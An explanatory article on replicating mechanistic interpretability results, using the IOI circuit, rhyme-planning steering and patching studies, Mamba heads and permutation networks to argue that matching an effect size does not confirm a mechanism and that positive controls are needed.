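# Positive controls in replications of mechanistic interpretability results

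## What a mechanistic result claims and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by finding the internal parts that do it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes much of this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, propose a job for each part, and test the proposal. They often test it by interfering with a part and measuring what happens to the output. Laboratory scientists routinely use a positive control, which is a test case where the effect is known to exist, to check that their tools work. A team replicating an interpretability result needs a similar check, because if its tools cannot detect a known effect, it learns little from failing to find the disputed one.

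### Inside a language model

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, which passes through 12 layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Activations are the numbers that the network computes, in the residual stream or elsewhere, while it processes a particular text. They change with every text, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

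Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head "attends" to an earlier token when it gives that token more weight in gathering information. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the running total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

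Given the sentence "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 Small ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced it to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Their main measure was the logit difference, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. These figures are the baseline, measured with no intervention on the model.

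### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a part's contribution. In the example, a researcher ablates one head and checks whether "Mary" still outscores "John". The crudest version sets the head's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the head's average output. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name is present but removes which name it is.

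Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. A researcher might save a head's output on "Mary gave an apple to", paste it into the run on "John gave an apple to", and see whether the predicted recipient shifts from "Mary" towards "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that using two nearly identical sentences tests only the difference between them, because everything they share, such as being in English, stays fixed.

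The direction of the paste affects what the test shows. Pasting activations from an altered sentence into the original run shows which activations are necessary for the answer, while pasting from the original run into the altered one shows which are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the case of a part that responds only when two earlier parts, A and B, are both right. Spoiling A breaks the answer, but restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still wrong. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings back the answer, but spoiling A alone does nothing. A replicating team that pastes in the opposite direction from the original study could therefore get a null result on a part that matters.

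Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of removing or swapping part of them. A researcher could average the activations over sentences where the answer is "Mary", subtract the average over sentences where it is "John", and add the difference during a new run to see whether "Mary" becomes more likely. The difference is called a steering vector, and computing it from activations is called extraction.

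Many heads and individual neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs, so they are not always the most useful parts to study. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite the activation at each token as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used one with 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small's 768-number activations. Many features respond to a recognisable topic. A cross-layer transcoder also uses features, but it imitates the computation of the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Researchers can then follow chains of features from input to output, as Anthropic's researchers did when they reported that a model plans its rhymes in advance.

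### Behaviour, effect and mechanism

A published result usually includes claims about a behaviour, a causal effect and a mechanism. Each claim needs different evidence, and a replication can confirm one without the others.

The behaviour is what the unmodified model does, and even this depends on how it is scored. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a success only when the first word GPT-2 Small generated was the right name, and got 79.7% on 300 sentences. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 99.3% figure is how often the right name scored higher than the other name. The model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still generate a different word. The first-word test is stricter, so the lower percentage does not mean that the model performed worse.

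A causal effect is the change an intervention produces, and its effect size is how much the measured quantity changes. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads outside their circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original. The effect size depends partly on the ablation method. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that grades the IOI evidence, cites later work by Miller and colleagues (2024) in which the same circuit retains less than 50% under other kinds of ablation. A small effect can also make an important component look irrelevant. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three heads that appeared to write the answer, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads took over.

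A mechanism claim states that particular internal parts produce the behaviour in a particular way. For IOI the claim has three steps:

1. Duplicate Token Heads register that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for subject) turn later heads' attention away from "John".
3. Name Mover Heads copy the name that remains, "Mary", to the output.

Wang and colleagues gathered separate evidence for each step. For the copying step, they computed what a Name Mover Head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the inhibition step, they patched the S-Inhibition Heads and found that the Name Mover Heads' attention moved back towards "John".

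Wang and colleagues also used the claim to predict a failure. If the model works by detecting duplicates, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should make it score "John" above "Mary" more often. Adding one raised the share of such cases from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead gave 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. This is good evidence that the model detects duplicates, but not that duplicate detection fully explains its behavior. The model still scored "Mary" higher in about three quarters of the cases where "Mary" was repeated, and they acknowledge that they do not fully understand why.

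*Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, points out that a measurable patching effect does not prove that the model uses the proposed route, because the effect can flow through dormant or parallel pathways.

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study, a behaviour held up under further testing but the mechanism proposed to explain it did not. GPT-2 Small failed on 93.3% of their IOI sentences in which the object changing hands was "the keys", and on 7.5% of the rest. One feature, automatically labelled "cryptographic keys", was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes, which suggested that the model confused door keys with encryption keys and that this disrupted the task. Ablating the feature did not improve accuracy on the keys sentences, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. Across five random samples of sentences, the failure rate stayed between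 75% and 93.3%, but the feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one. The test ruled out the simplest explanation, that this feature alone caused the failures, though Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that the cause may still lie in several features acting together or in an earlier layer.

### Reruns, replications and generalisation tests

A rerun uses the original code, weights and data. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for this. A successful rerun shows that the published numbers came from the published computation, but not that the computation was correct, since an undetected coding error will produce the same wrong number twice. Reruns are still worth doing, because several systematic efforts across the sciences failed in more than half of their attempts, mainly because the original researchers had not given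 enough detail about their data, code and workflow.

A replication tests an earlier result again and judges it by stated criteria. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) argue that a study is a replication only if every possible outcome would bear on the original claim, with agreement raising confidence in it and disagreement lowering it. Copying the procedure does not make a study a replication. Replications in psychology normally use new participants. An interpretability team can download the same network that the first team studied, so it has to use new sentences, independent code or a different method.

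*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) checked the IOI circuit by scoring each head's relevance in a different way, and reported "significant but not perfect agreement" with the original analysis. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) started from sparse autoencoder features and also found a circuit close to the original, along with subtle differences between sentences that name Mary first and sentences that name John first. Agreement between methods makes it less likely that the heads are an artefact of one technique. Disagreement would have been harder to interpret, because the new method could have been at fault.

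A generalisation test takes the same claim to a model, task or dataset that the original did not use. Nosek and Errington count a test as a replication only if a contrary result would reduce confidence in the original claim. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the IOI circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and found all of its components active there, though one type of head behaved differently. In GPT-2 Small, these heads attend to all the names and lower their scores, while the equivalent head in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the second "John". They also examined a task about the colours of objects and found that 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%) were the same. These results extend the claim, but the claim about GPT-2 Small would have stood even if GPT-2 Medium had used a different circuit. A generalisation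 test can also keep the model and change the sentences. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does this with sentences that name Mary two or three times, where the three-step algorithm should struggle or fail.

Researchers do not use these labels consistently. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses "replication" for a repeat of its GPT-2 experiments on a different model, DistilGPT2. The boundary can also move as researchers learn more. Nosek and Errington recall Otto Loewi's experiment showing that a frog's vagus nerve releases a chemical signal, which other scientists failed to repeat. Loewi had used winter frogs and the others had used summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently. The apparent failed replications were therefore tests under a condition that nobody had recognised as different.

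### Controls in the laboratory and in interpretability

A PCR test for a virus copies any viral genetic material in a sample, and a fluorescent probe glows as the copies build up. Alongside the patients' samples, the laboratory runs a positive control, a sample known to contain the viral sequence, which should glow. It also runs a negative control, a test case where the effect should be absent. Here that is a sample of only water, which should stay dark.

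The first COVID-19 test kits from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) show why a test is also run on water. The CDC began sending them to state laboratories on February 5, 2020, and within days several laboratories reported signals in samples with no virus. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, later ran a kit from that batch. For one of its three viral targets, 97% of the water samples tested positive because two of the ingredients were binding to each other and producing a signal without any virus. A second target gave false signals in 2% of water samples, which Lee and colleagues traced to contamination with synthetic DNA. The positive control could not have exposed either fault, since a sample containing the virus is supposed to produce a signal.

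Interpretability researchers have borrowed the terms "positive control" and "negative control". A positive control might be an attention head whose role earlier work has established. If a team's patching code cannot detect that head's effect, its failure to find a new effect is weak evidence that there is none. For a negative control, researchers often intervene on randomly chosen parts of the model. Merullo and colleagues blocked three heads that they believed carried the question in the colour task, and accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. When they blocked random heads from the same layers, accuracy was 49.9%.

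Interpretability has no agreed standard for testing mechanistic results or choosing the controls. PCR has had a standard since 2009, and Bustin, Ruijter and colleagues (2025) updated its guidance, including the guidance on controls, in *MIQE 2.0*. They also complain that many published studies still lack transparency and use inappropriate methods. In interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, finds that different methods use incompatible metrics, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls on the field to write guidelines. Studies use the word "control" for different kinds of comparison, and none of the following examples is a positive control. Moghadasi and Ghaderi apply the word to their ablation, to a comparison with raw activations and to repeat runs with new random seeds. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*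 compares its chosen heads with random heads and with heads from the same layers. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), the decisive control is a direction computed by the same procedure from shuffled labels, which reproduced most of an effect that a random direction had not.

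## Why matching an effect size is not enough

A replication can match the original's effect size without reproducing its mechanism, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same effect size. If steering makes a model produce a certain word half the time in both studies, the result seems to hold, but the steering may have worked differently in each.

### What the usual measures leave out

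Four measures are common:

- Absolute probability is how likely the model is to produce a given word during the intervention.
- A probability ratio divides that figure by the word's probability at baseline.
- A logit difference is the measure that Wang and colleagues used for "Mary" and "John".
- A behaviour rate is the share of generated texts that show the behaviour, such as lines that end on a chosen rhyme.

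The same result can look very different in logits and in probabilities. A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1, so a logit difference of d makes one word e^d times as likely as the other. GPT-2 Small's average difference of 3.56 on the "Mary" sentences makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", but the probabilities could be 70% and 2%, or 0.7% and 0.02%. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* points out that switching between logits and probabilities can even change which parts of a model rank as most important.

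An effect size does not identify a mechanism. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" grows by 2 if an intervention raises the logit for "Mary" by 2, lowers the logit for "John" by 2, or combines smaller changes that add up to 2. One intervention could therefore strengthen the heads that copy "Mary" while another weakens a component that promotes "John", and the measured effect would be the same. A behaviour rate is even weaker evidence of a mechanism, because everything the model computes between the intervention and the end of the text can affect it.

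### A model that seems to plan its rhymes

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The model produces one token at a time, so it might have improvised, looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it might have planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that led up to it.

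Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model planned its rhymes. Using a cross-layer transcoder, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the newline token, before the model began the second line. At each token position in turn, they suppressed those features and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, they injected a feature for a chosen word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan.

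A replicating team could match the 70% without finding a plan, for instance by steering the model towards "green" just as it reached the last word. Steering at the newline is more informative because the newline comes several words before the rhyme. If steering there changes the rhyme, something must carry the choice of word across the line.

### The same curve in a different place

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the same kind of steering on four small open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. This was a generalisation test, since Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are not public. To see which parts of the result carried over, Jacopin split it into three claims:

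1. Position specificity: steering works at only one position.
2. Newline site: that position is the newline before the line, and not the token just before the rhyme.
3. Newline plan: features for the planned word are active at the newline before the model writes the line.

A model that improvises its rhymes could also show position specificity, because steering just before the rhyme can push the model towards a word. The evidence for planning comes from the newline site and the newline plan.

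The experiments covered seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, which Jacopin calls cells. They differed from the original in how they found features. Lindsey and colleagues started from the word the model wrote and traced back to the features behind it. Jacopin had no tool for doing this with the open transcoders, and instead searched for features whose output pushes the model towards rhyming words. This search could miss features that represent a plan in some other form.

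Most of the prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words ending in "-out" and injected a feature for "around", at each position in turn and at eight strengths.

In all seven cells, steering worked at exactly one position, so a graph of the effect against position is flat except for one spike, like Anthropic's. But the spike was in a different place from Anthropic's, at the final token of the prompt in six cells and one token earlier in the seventh. A wider analysis of 444 pairings of a prompt with an injected feature found a detectable effect in 247, and the effect peaked at the final token in all 247. On Gemma 2 2B, steering there raised the probability of "around" to 0.457, while the same steering at any of the three newlines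 left it at about 0.00000005.

A reviewer of an earlier version suggested that any steering might work best at the final token. A vector added there directly affects the scores for the next word, whereas one added earlier can affect them only through attention. To check, Jacopin took the three cells with the largest effects and replaced the injected feature with ten random features from the same layer, and then with ten random directions of the same length. Each random feature favours a particular word. Injecting the feature at the final token raised that word's probability most for all ten features on Gemma, nine of ten on Llama and six of ten on Qwen. The rest had no clear peak.

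The location of the spike is therefore generic and is weak evidence of where the model chooses its rhyme. Its height is more specific to the feature. On Gemma, no random feature raised its own favoured word above 0.000004, compared with 0.48 for "around" at the best strength. On Llama, the figures were 0.003 and 0.85. On Qwen, the real feature was only about four times as strong as the best random one, and Jacopin does not count the Qwen result as evidence of a feature-specific effect.

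Jacopin's steering also worked differently from the original. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed active features, whereas the features Jacopin suppressed were inactive at the final token in all seven cells. (An earlier analysis mistakenly found some of them active because its code read the transcoder's input from the wrong point in the network.) Setting an inactive feature to a negative value adds a vector that points away from the old rhyme, rather than removing anything from the model, so "suppress and inject" meant steering with two vectors at once.

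Jacopin also looked directly for a plan at the newline by listing every active feature and counting those that pointed to the coming rhyme. On Gemma, none of the active features at the newlines did, compared with 0.28% at tokens in the middle of lines. On Llama, the share was 1.02% at the newlines and 2.06% in the middle of lines. Three of the Qwen cells had higher shares at the newlines, by less than 0.1 percentage points. This count used one poem per cell and would have missed a plan whose features do not point directly to rhyming words.

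### Large ratios and tiny probabilities

The spikes had the same shape in every cell, but their heights differed enormously. The table gives Jacopin's best result for the injected word in each cell.

| Model | Rhyme family | Baseline probability | Probability with steering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | -out | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.482 | 9,974,880 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | -ee | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.853 | 806,260 |
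| Qwen3-0.6B, smaller transcoder | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0091 | 33,860 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | -teen | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 157 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | -teen | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | -ation | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 |

A 33,860-fold increase still leaves the word's probability below 0.01 because the baseline was so small, and the model will hardly ever write it. For the same reason, two studies can report the same ratio for very different effects. A ratio of 150 could mean a rise from 0.005 to 0.75, or from 0.00000003 to 0.0000045. Jacopin counts steering as changing behaviour only when the absolute probability reaches 0.1, and only the Gemma and Llama cells meet that threshold.

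Tiny baselines also inflated the ratios for the random controls. Jacopin had decided in advance that a random direction should not raise the target word's probability more than tenfold, and only Gemma met that limit. In the other two cells, the targets were the common words "that" and "myself", and many random draws made them 10 to 200 times as likely. But no draw in any cell raised the target's probability above 0.00007, so Jacopin switched to a limit on absolute probability and disclosed the change. The switch is reasonable, but passing a limit chosen after seeing the data is weaker evidence than passing one chosen beforehand.

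The effect size also depended heavily on choices that have little to do with how the model writes poetry. In the Qwen cell with the smaller transcoder, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme raised the ratio from 3.5 to 33,860. The best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25, and Lindsey and colleagues did not publish theirs. They also did not publish baseline probabilities, so nobody can calculate the ratio a replication would have to match. A team could therefore come close to a published number by trying enough settings.

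### Letting the model write the whole line

If a poem stops just before its last word, the model has nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a second experiment, closer to the original, in which the prompt ended at the newline after the third line and the model wrote the whole fourth line. Jacopin applied the steering at that newline. Across four pairings of model and transcoder, the models wrote 8,640 lines, a quarter of them without steering and the rest with suppression, injection or both.

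The steering was meant to change the rhyme, but it strongly affected the first word of the line instead and left the rhyme much as it was. On Gemma, "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none at baseline. On Llama, the injected word came first in 470 of 540 lines, compared with one at baseline. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out.", which still ends on the poem's own rhyme. The newline was now the last token of the prompt, so steering there made the model more likely to write the injected word next, as it had in the shorter test, and the effect had faded by the end of the line.

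Jacopin also steered at each earlier token in turn and measured the probability of the injected word in the last position of the line. In all 36 runs, this probability was highest when steering at a token inside the new line, not at the newline itself. On Gemma, the median probability was 0.88 when steering at the best position and 0.00007 when steering at the newline.

The one result that seemed to support planning depended on lines that contained the word "around". Jacopin had chosen in advance to measure the share of lines whose last word belonged to the injected rhyme group. On Gemma, steering raised this from 21 of 720 lines to 38, an increase that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. But "around" belongs to that group, so a line that merely repeated it counted as a success. Without the lines that ended on "around", the counts were 17 at baseline and 23 with steering, a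 difference that could easily be due to chance. Without any of the lines that contained "around", they were 17 and 0.

The recount is good evidence that steering did not redirect the rhyme, but poor evidence for Jacopin's interpretation of the reversal, which is that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself. Because 703 of the steered lines contain "around", the strictest count leaves only 17 lines that could qualify, and at the baseline rate fewer than one of those would end in the rhyme group. Jacopin also devised the recount after seeing the results, and labels it exploratory.

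The experiment could not have detected redirection rates below 1.3% to 6.1%, depending on the cell. These limits are far below the 70% that Lindsey and colleagues found.

Another of Jacopin's tests did match a published number. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, proposed simpler ways to look for planning, including a steering vector. When Jacopin followed their procedure on Llama 3.2 3B, the share of lines that rhymed fell from 60% to 30%, matching their headline result. On Gemma 2 2B, however, steering made the model rhyme more often, by 20 percentage points at one setting. The vectors also differed about tenfold in length between small models from different families, so multiplying them all by the same number steered some models far more strongly than others. This kind of steering also changed how often a model rhymed without controlling which word it used. The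 match on Llama confirms that the vector affects rhyming, but not that the model plans a particular word.

### Replacing the newline

All of Jacopin's steering relied on features or vectors that might have been the wrong ones. Activation patching avoids this problem because it uses activations the model itself produced. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems identical up to the last word of the third line, which sets the rhyme for the fourth, then copied the model's entire state at the newline, in every layer, from one poem into the other. If the newline held a plan, the fourth line should have switched to the other poem's rhyme.

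It did so in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching, compared with 4 of 1,260 without. Chance could explain the difference (p = 0.12), and the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The two newline states differed, so there was something to transfer, and the patch had a small effect on the text. The new line opened with the other poem's rhyme word 33 times, compared with 4 at baseline. The newline apparently held some information about the rhyme word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

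This is Jacopin's best evidence against a plan at the newline, though it comes only from Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on poems of this form. The checks on the patching code confirmed that the rhyme stayed the same when it should, such as when a poem's newline was copied onto itself, but none tested a patch that should have changed the rhyme.

### Not recovered, but not refuted

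Jacopin writes that the newline site and the newline plan were "not recovered" and avoids the word "refuted". An earlier version of the paper stated as a finding that the models improvise. Reviewers objected that this was an inference from not finding a plan, and Jacopin agreed.

Three explanations fit the results. The models may improvise. They may plan in a form that the transcoder features do not capture, although the patching test makes this less likely for Gemma. Or they may be too small to plan, in which case Claude 3.5 Haiku could work as Lindsey and colleagues described. Jacopin estimates that Claude is 100 to 1,000 times the size of the tested models, and none of the experiments involved Claude.

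A team that looked only for a single sharp spike would have reported a successful replication in all seven cells. Jacopin concludes that a replication can reproduce the curve without reproducing the circuit.

### Whether planning appears with scale

The idea that small models are too small to plan has some support. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They call something planning only if an internal representation of a word both causes the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and shapes the words before it so that the planned word fits (backward planning).

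In their simplest task, the model has to anticipate only one word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it should write "an", because the word after the article will be "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. It had features for "accountant" that were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Strengthening the equivalent features in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models made "an" much more likely in cases they had been getting wrong, so those models seem to have an early form of the same mechanism.

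Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen turned down the rhyme features at the end of the first line and turned up those from another couplet. The largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written under steering and had the model fill it in again. If those lines had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them than after the original lines. While steered towards the new rhyme, it produced it about equally often after both. Jacopin credits this work with reproducing rhyme planning, but Hanna and Ameisen found that in most couplets the model writes the second line with little planning and looks back for the rhyme near the end. That is closer to improvisation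 than to what Lindsey and colleagues reported.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied larger models from three families. They first used probes, simple classifiers that predict the coming rhyme from the model's activations. Probes at the newline could predict the rhyme, and their advantage over probes at later positions was clearest in the largest models. A researcher who stopped there might have reported that planning emerges with scale in all three families.

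Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui replaced the state at the newline with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. Patching a single layer made Gemma-3-27B adopt the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. When they patched all layers at once, the rate was 67% in Gemma-3-27B and between 0% and 7% in the 13 other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large. Most of those 13 models did change their rhyme when Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line instead. These models evidently took the rhyme from that word and made little or no use of the information at the newline.

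The result for Gemma-3-27B comes from five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval around the 63% is 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also traced the mechanism to five attention heads that bring the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Patching only that route produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, while patching five random heads produced it 0% of the time.

So an open model can have a newline site, and patching can find it. This makes Jacopin's null result on Gemma 2 2B more credible, although the two studies used different code. Size alone is a poor explanation for why some models have the site, since a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, had none. Ma and Rui do not know what sets Gemma-3-27B apart. They also did not test whether it has features for specific planned words, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to, so the full result of Lindsey and colleagues has not yet been replicated.

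### Different heads, same damage

In the rhyme studies, the same kind of curve came from different places in the text, but the same effect can also come from different parts of a single model. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found this in Mamba, a family of language models that carry forward a compressed summary of the text instead of looking back over all the earlier tokens. A gate controls how strongly each new token changes the summary, and it opens unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker at the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang call this the state sink.

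In the Mamba-2 version, groups of channels called heads share a gate. Jiang and Zhang selected the heads whose gates responded specifically to the start of the text, about 5% of the total in a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Suppressing their output badly damaged the model's predictions for the first few tokens. Suppressing the heads that were most active overall did at least as much damage, although the two sets had only 13 of 254 heads in common. Many researchers would have concluded from the first result alone that they had found the circuit. Comparing each set with random sets of the same size would not have corrected them, because both sets did more damage than the random ones.

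The 2.7-billion-parameter model passed all 30 trials of a test that involves finding a fact in a longer text, but failed all 30 when the selected heads were suppressed. The heads clearly matter, though what they do is less clear. Jiang and Zhang picked them for how their gates responded, but disturbing the gates' input raised the model's prediction error by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. An increase of 1.5 nats makes the correct token about 4.5 times less likely on average. The signal used to identify the heads was therefore not the main source of their effect.

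If one team had found the first set and another team the second, their effect sizes would have agreed even though their lists shared few heads. Each team would have correctly identified heads that matter, but would have been wrong to call them the only circuit.

### Two explanations of one network

Two teams can also study the same parts and disagree about what those parts compute. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. A network receives two permutations of five items and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Five items have only 120 permutations, so researchers can check every possible input.

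Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network does this with matrices. Matrices can represent permutations so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to applying two permutations in turn. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the product with each possible answer.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that move the fifth item to first place. One neuron can test whether the combined permutation belongs to that coset. Suppose the first permutation moves the fifth item to place j, and the second moves the item in place k to first place. The combination moves the fifth item to first place only if j equals k. The neuron gives the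 second permutation a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on k, and gives the first the negative of the value for j, so the two cancel exactly when j equals k. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, the network can identify any permutation.

Most of the evidence fits both explanations. Chughtai and colleagues showed, for example, that the network's output scores correlate with a quantity calculated from the matrices, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets would produce the same correlation. Both groups also removed neurons and found that the ones they had identified were essential to the network's accuracy. Comparing the sizes of these effects could not have settled which explanation was correct.

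Stander and colleagues then tried interventions based on the coset account. Reversing the sign of one input's values should stop the two inputs' values from cancelling, and accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0%. Reversing both signs should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Each neuron also sets negative sums to zero. A negative sum is as informative as a positive one for testing whether two values cancel, so a neuron that kept the size of the sum and dropped only its sign should do better. When they made that change, the network's error fell further. They argued that the matrix account does not predict this.

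*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated these interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and the results went in the same direction. The original results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although it could have counted against the account if the interventions had failed.

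Wu and colleagues found that each earlier team had described part of the mechanism. In these networks, the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. For permutations of five items, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each neuron uses a pair of vectors from the set. This explains why the weights look as if they come from matrices. It also explains the cosets, because many different permutations move a given vector to the same place, and the neuron responds to all of them in the same way. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons would multiply the matrices, nor had Stander and colleagues explained why the network's particular values worked, when many other values would also cancel.

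Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by writing programs that use each one as a shortcut to calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy, without running every input. A mistaken explanation gives a poor guarantee, because the program has to allow for every way the network departs from it. They trained 100 networks, and their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the 100, but Wu and colleagues caution that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the program may have set the minimum too low. Every network showed both patterns that the earlier teams had reported, yet Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

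## What a positive control is and what its failure means

Jacopin's patching test found no plan at the newline, but no check had shown that the code could transfer a plan. A patch expected to change the rhyme would have been a positive control.

In interpretability, a positive control applies the instrument used in the disputed case to a case where researchers already know that some internal part of the model has an effect. The instrument is everything used to reach a conclusion about the model, including the intervention code, the features or vectors, the measure, the number of examples and the threshold for success. Evidence for the known effect has to be independent of the instrument, or the test would be circular.

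For the rhyme experiments, a team could first patch the last word of the first line, since this patch changed the rhyme in many of Ma and Rui's models. If the rhyme changes, the code can transfer a rhyme, and a null result from patching the newline becomes more credible.

### Checks that are not positive controls

Replicating teams run several other checks that look similar. The table shows how each would work on the "Mary" sentences.

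| Check | What the team does | Expected result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Runs GPT-2 Small with no intervention | Average logit difference near 3.56 | A different model, or sentences it cannot handle |
| No-op check | Copies a head's output onto itself | No change | Code that disturbs the model by accident |
| Negative control | Patches randomly chosen heads | Little or no change | An instrument that produces effects by itself |
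| Positive control | Patches the S-Inhibition Heads | Name Mover Heads attend more to "John" | An instrument that misses real effects |

The no-op check is the easiest to mistake for a positive control, since both test the software. However, it can't detect a bug that stops the patch from reaching the model. The output would not change, which is the correct result for a no-op check, so the broken code would pass. It would also pass the negative control and fail only the positive control.

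Researchers can get a known case by planting a circuit in a model, using a mechanism that other methods have established, or repeating the original result on the original model. They can be surest of the right answer with a planted circuit and least sure with the original result, but the planted circuit usually resembles the disputed case least and the original result resembles it most.

### Circuits planted on purpose

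Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2 Small. Its users know what each part of the transformer does because the program determined it.

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used two Tracr models to check a set of tests for circuits. One model reversed a sequence and the other calculated what share of its tokens were "x". There were three strict tests:

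- Equivalence: the circuit alone and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: the circuit has no connection it could do without.

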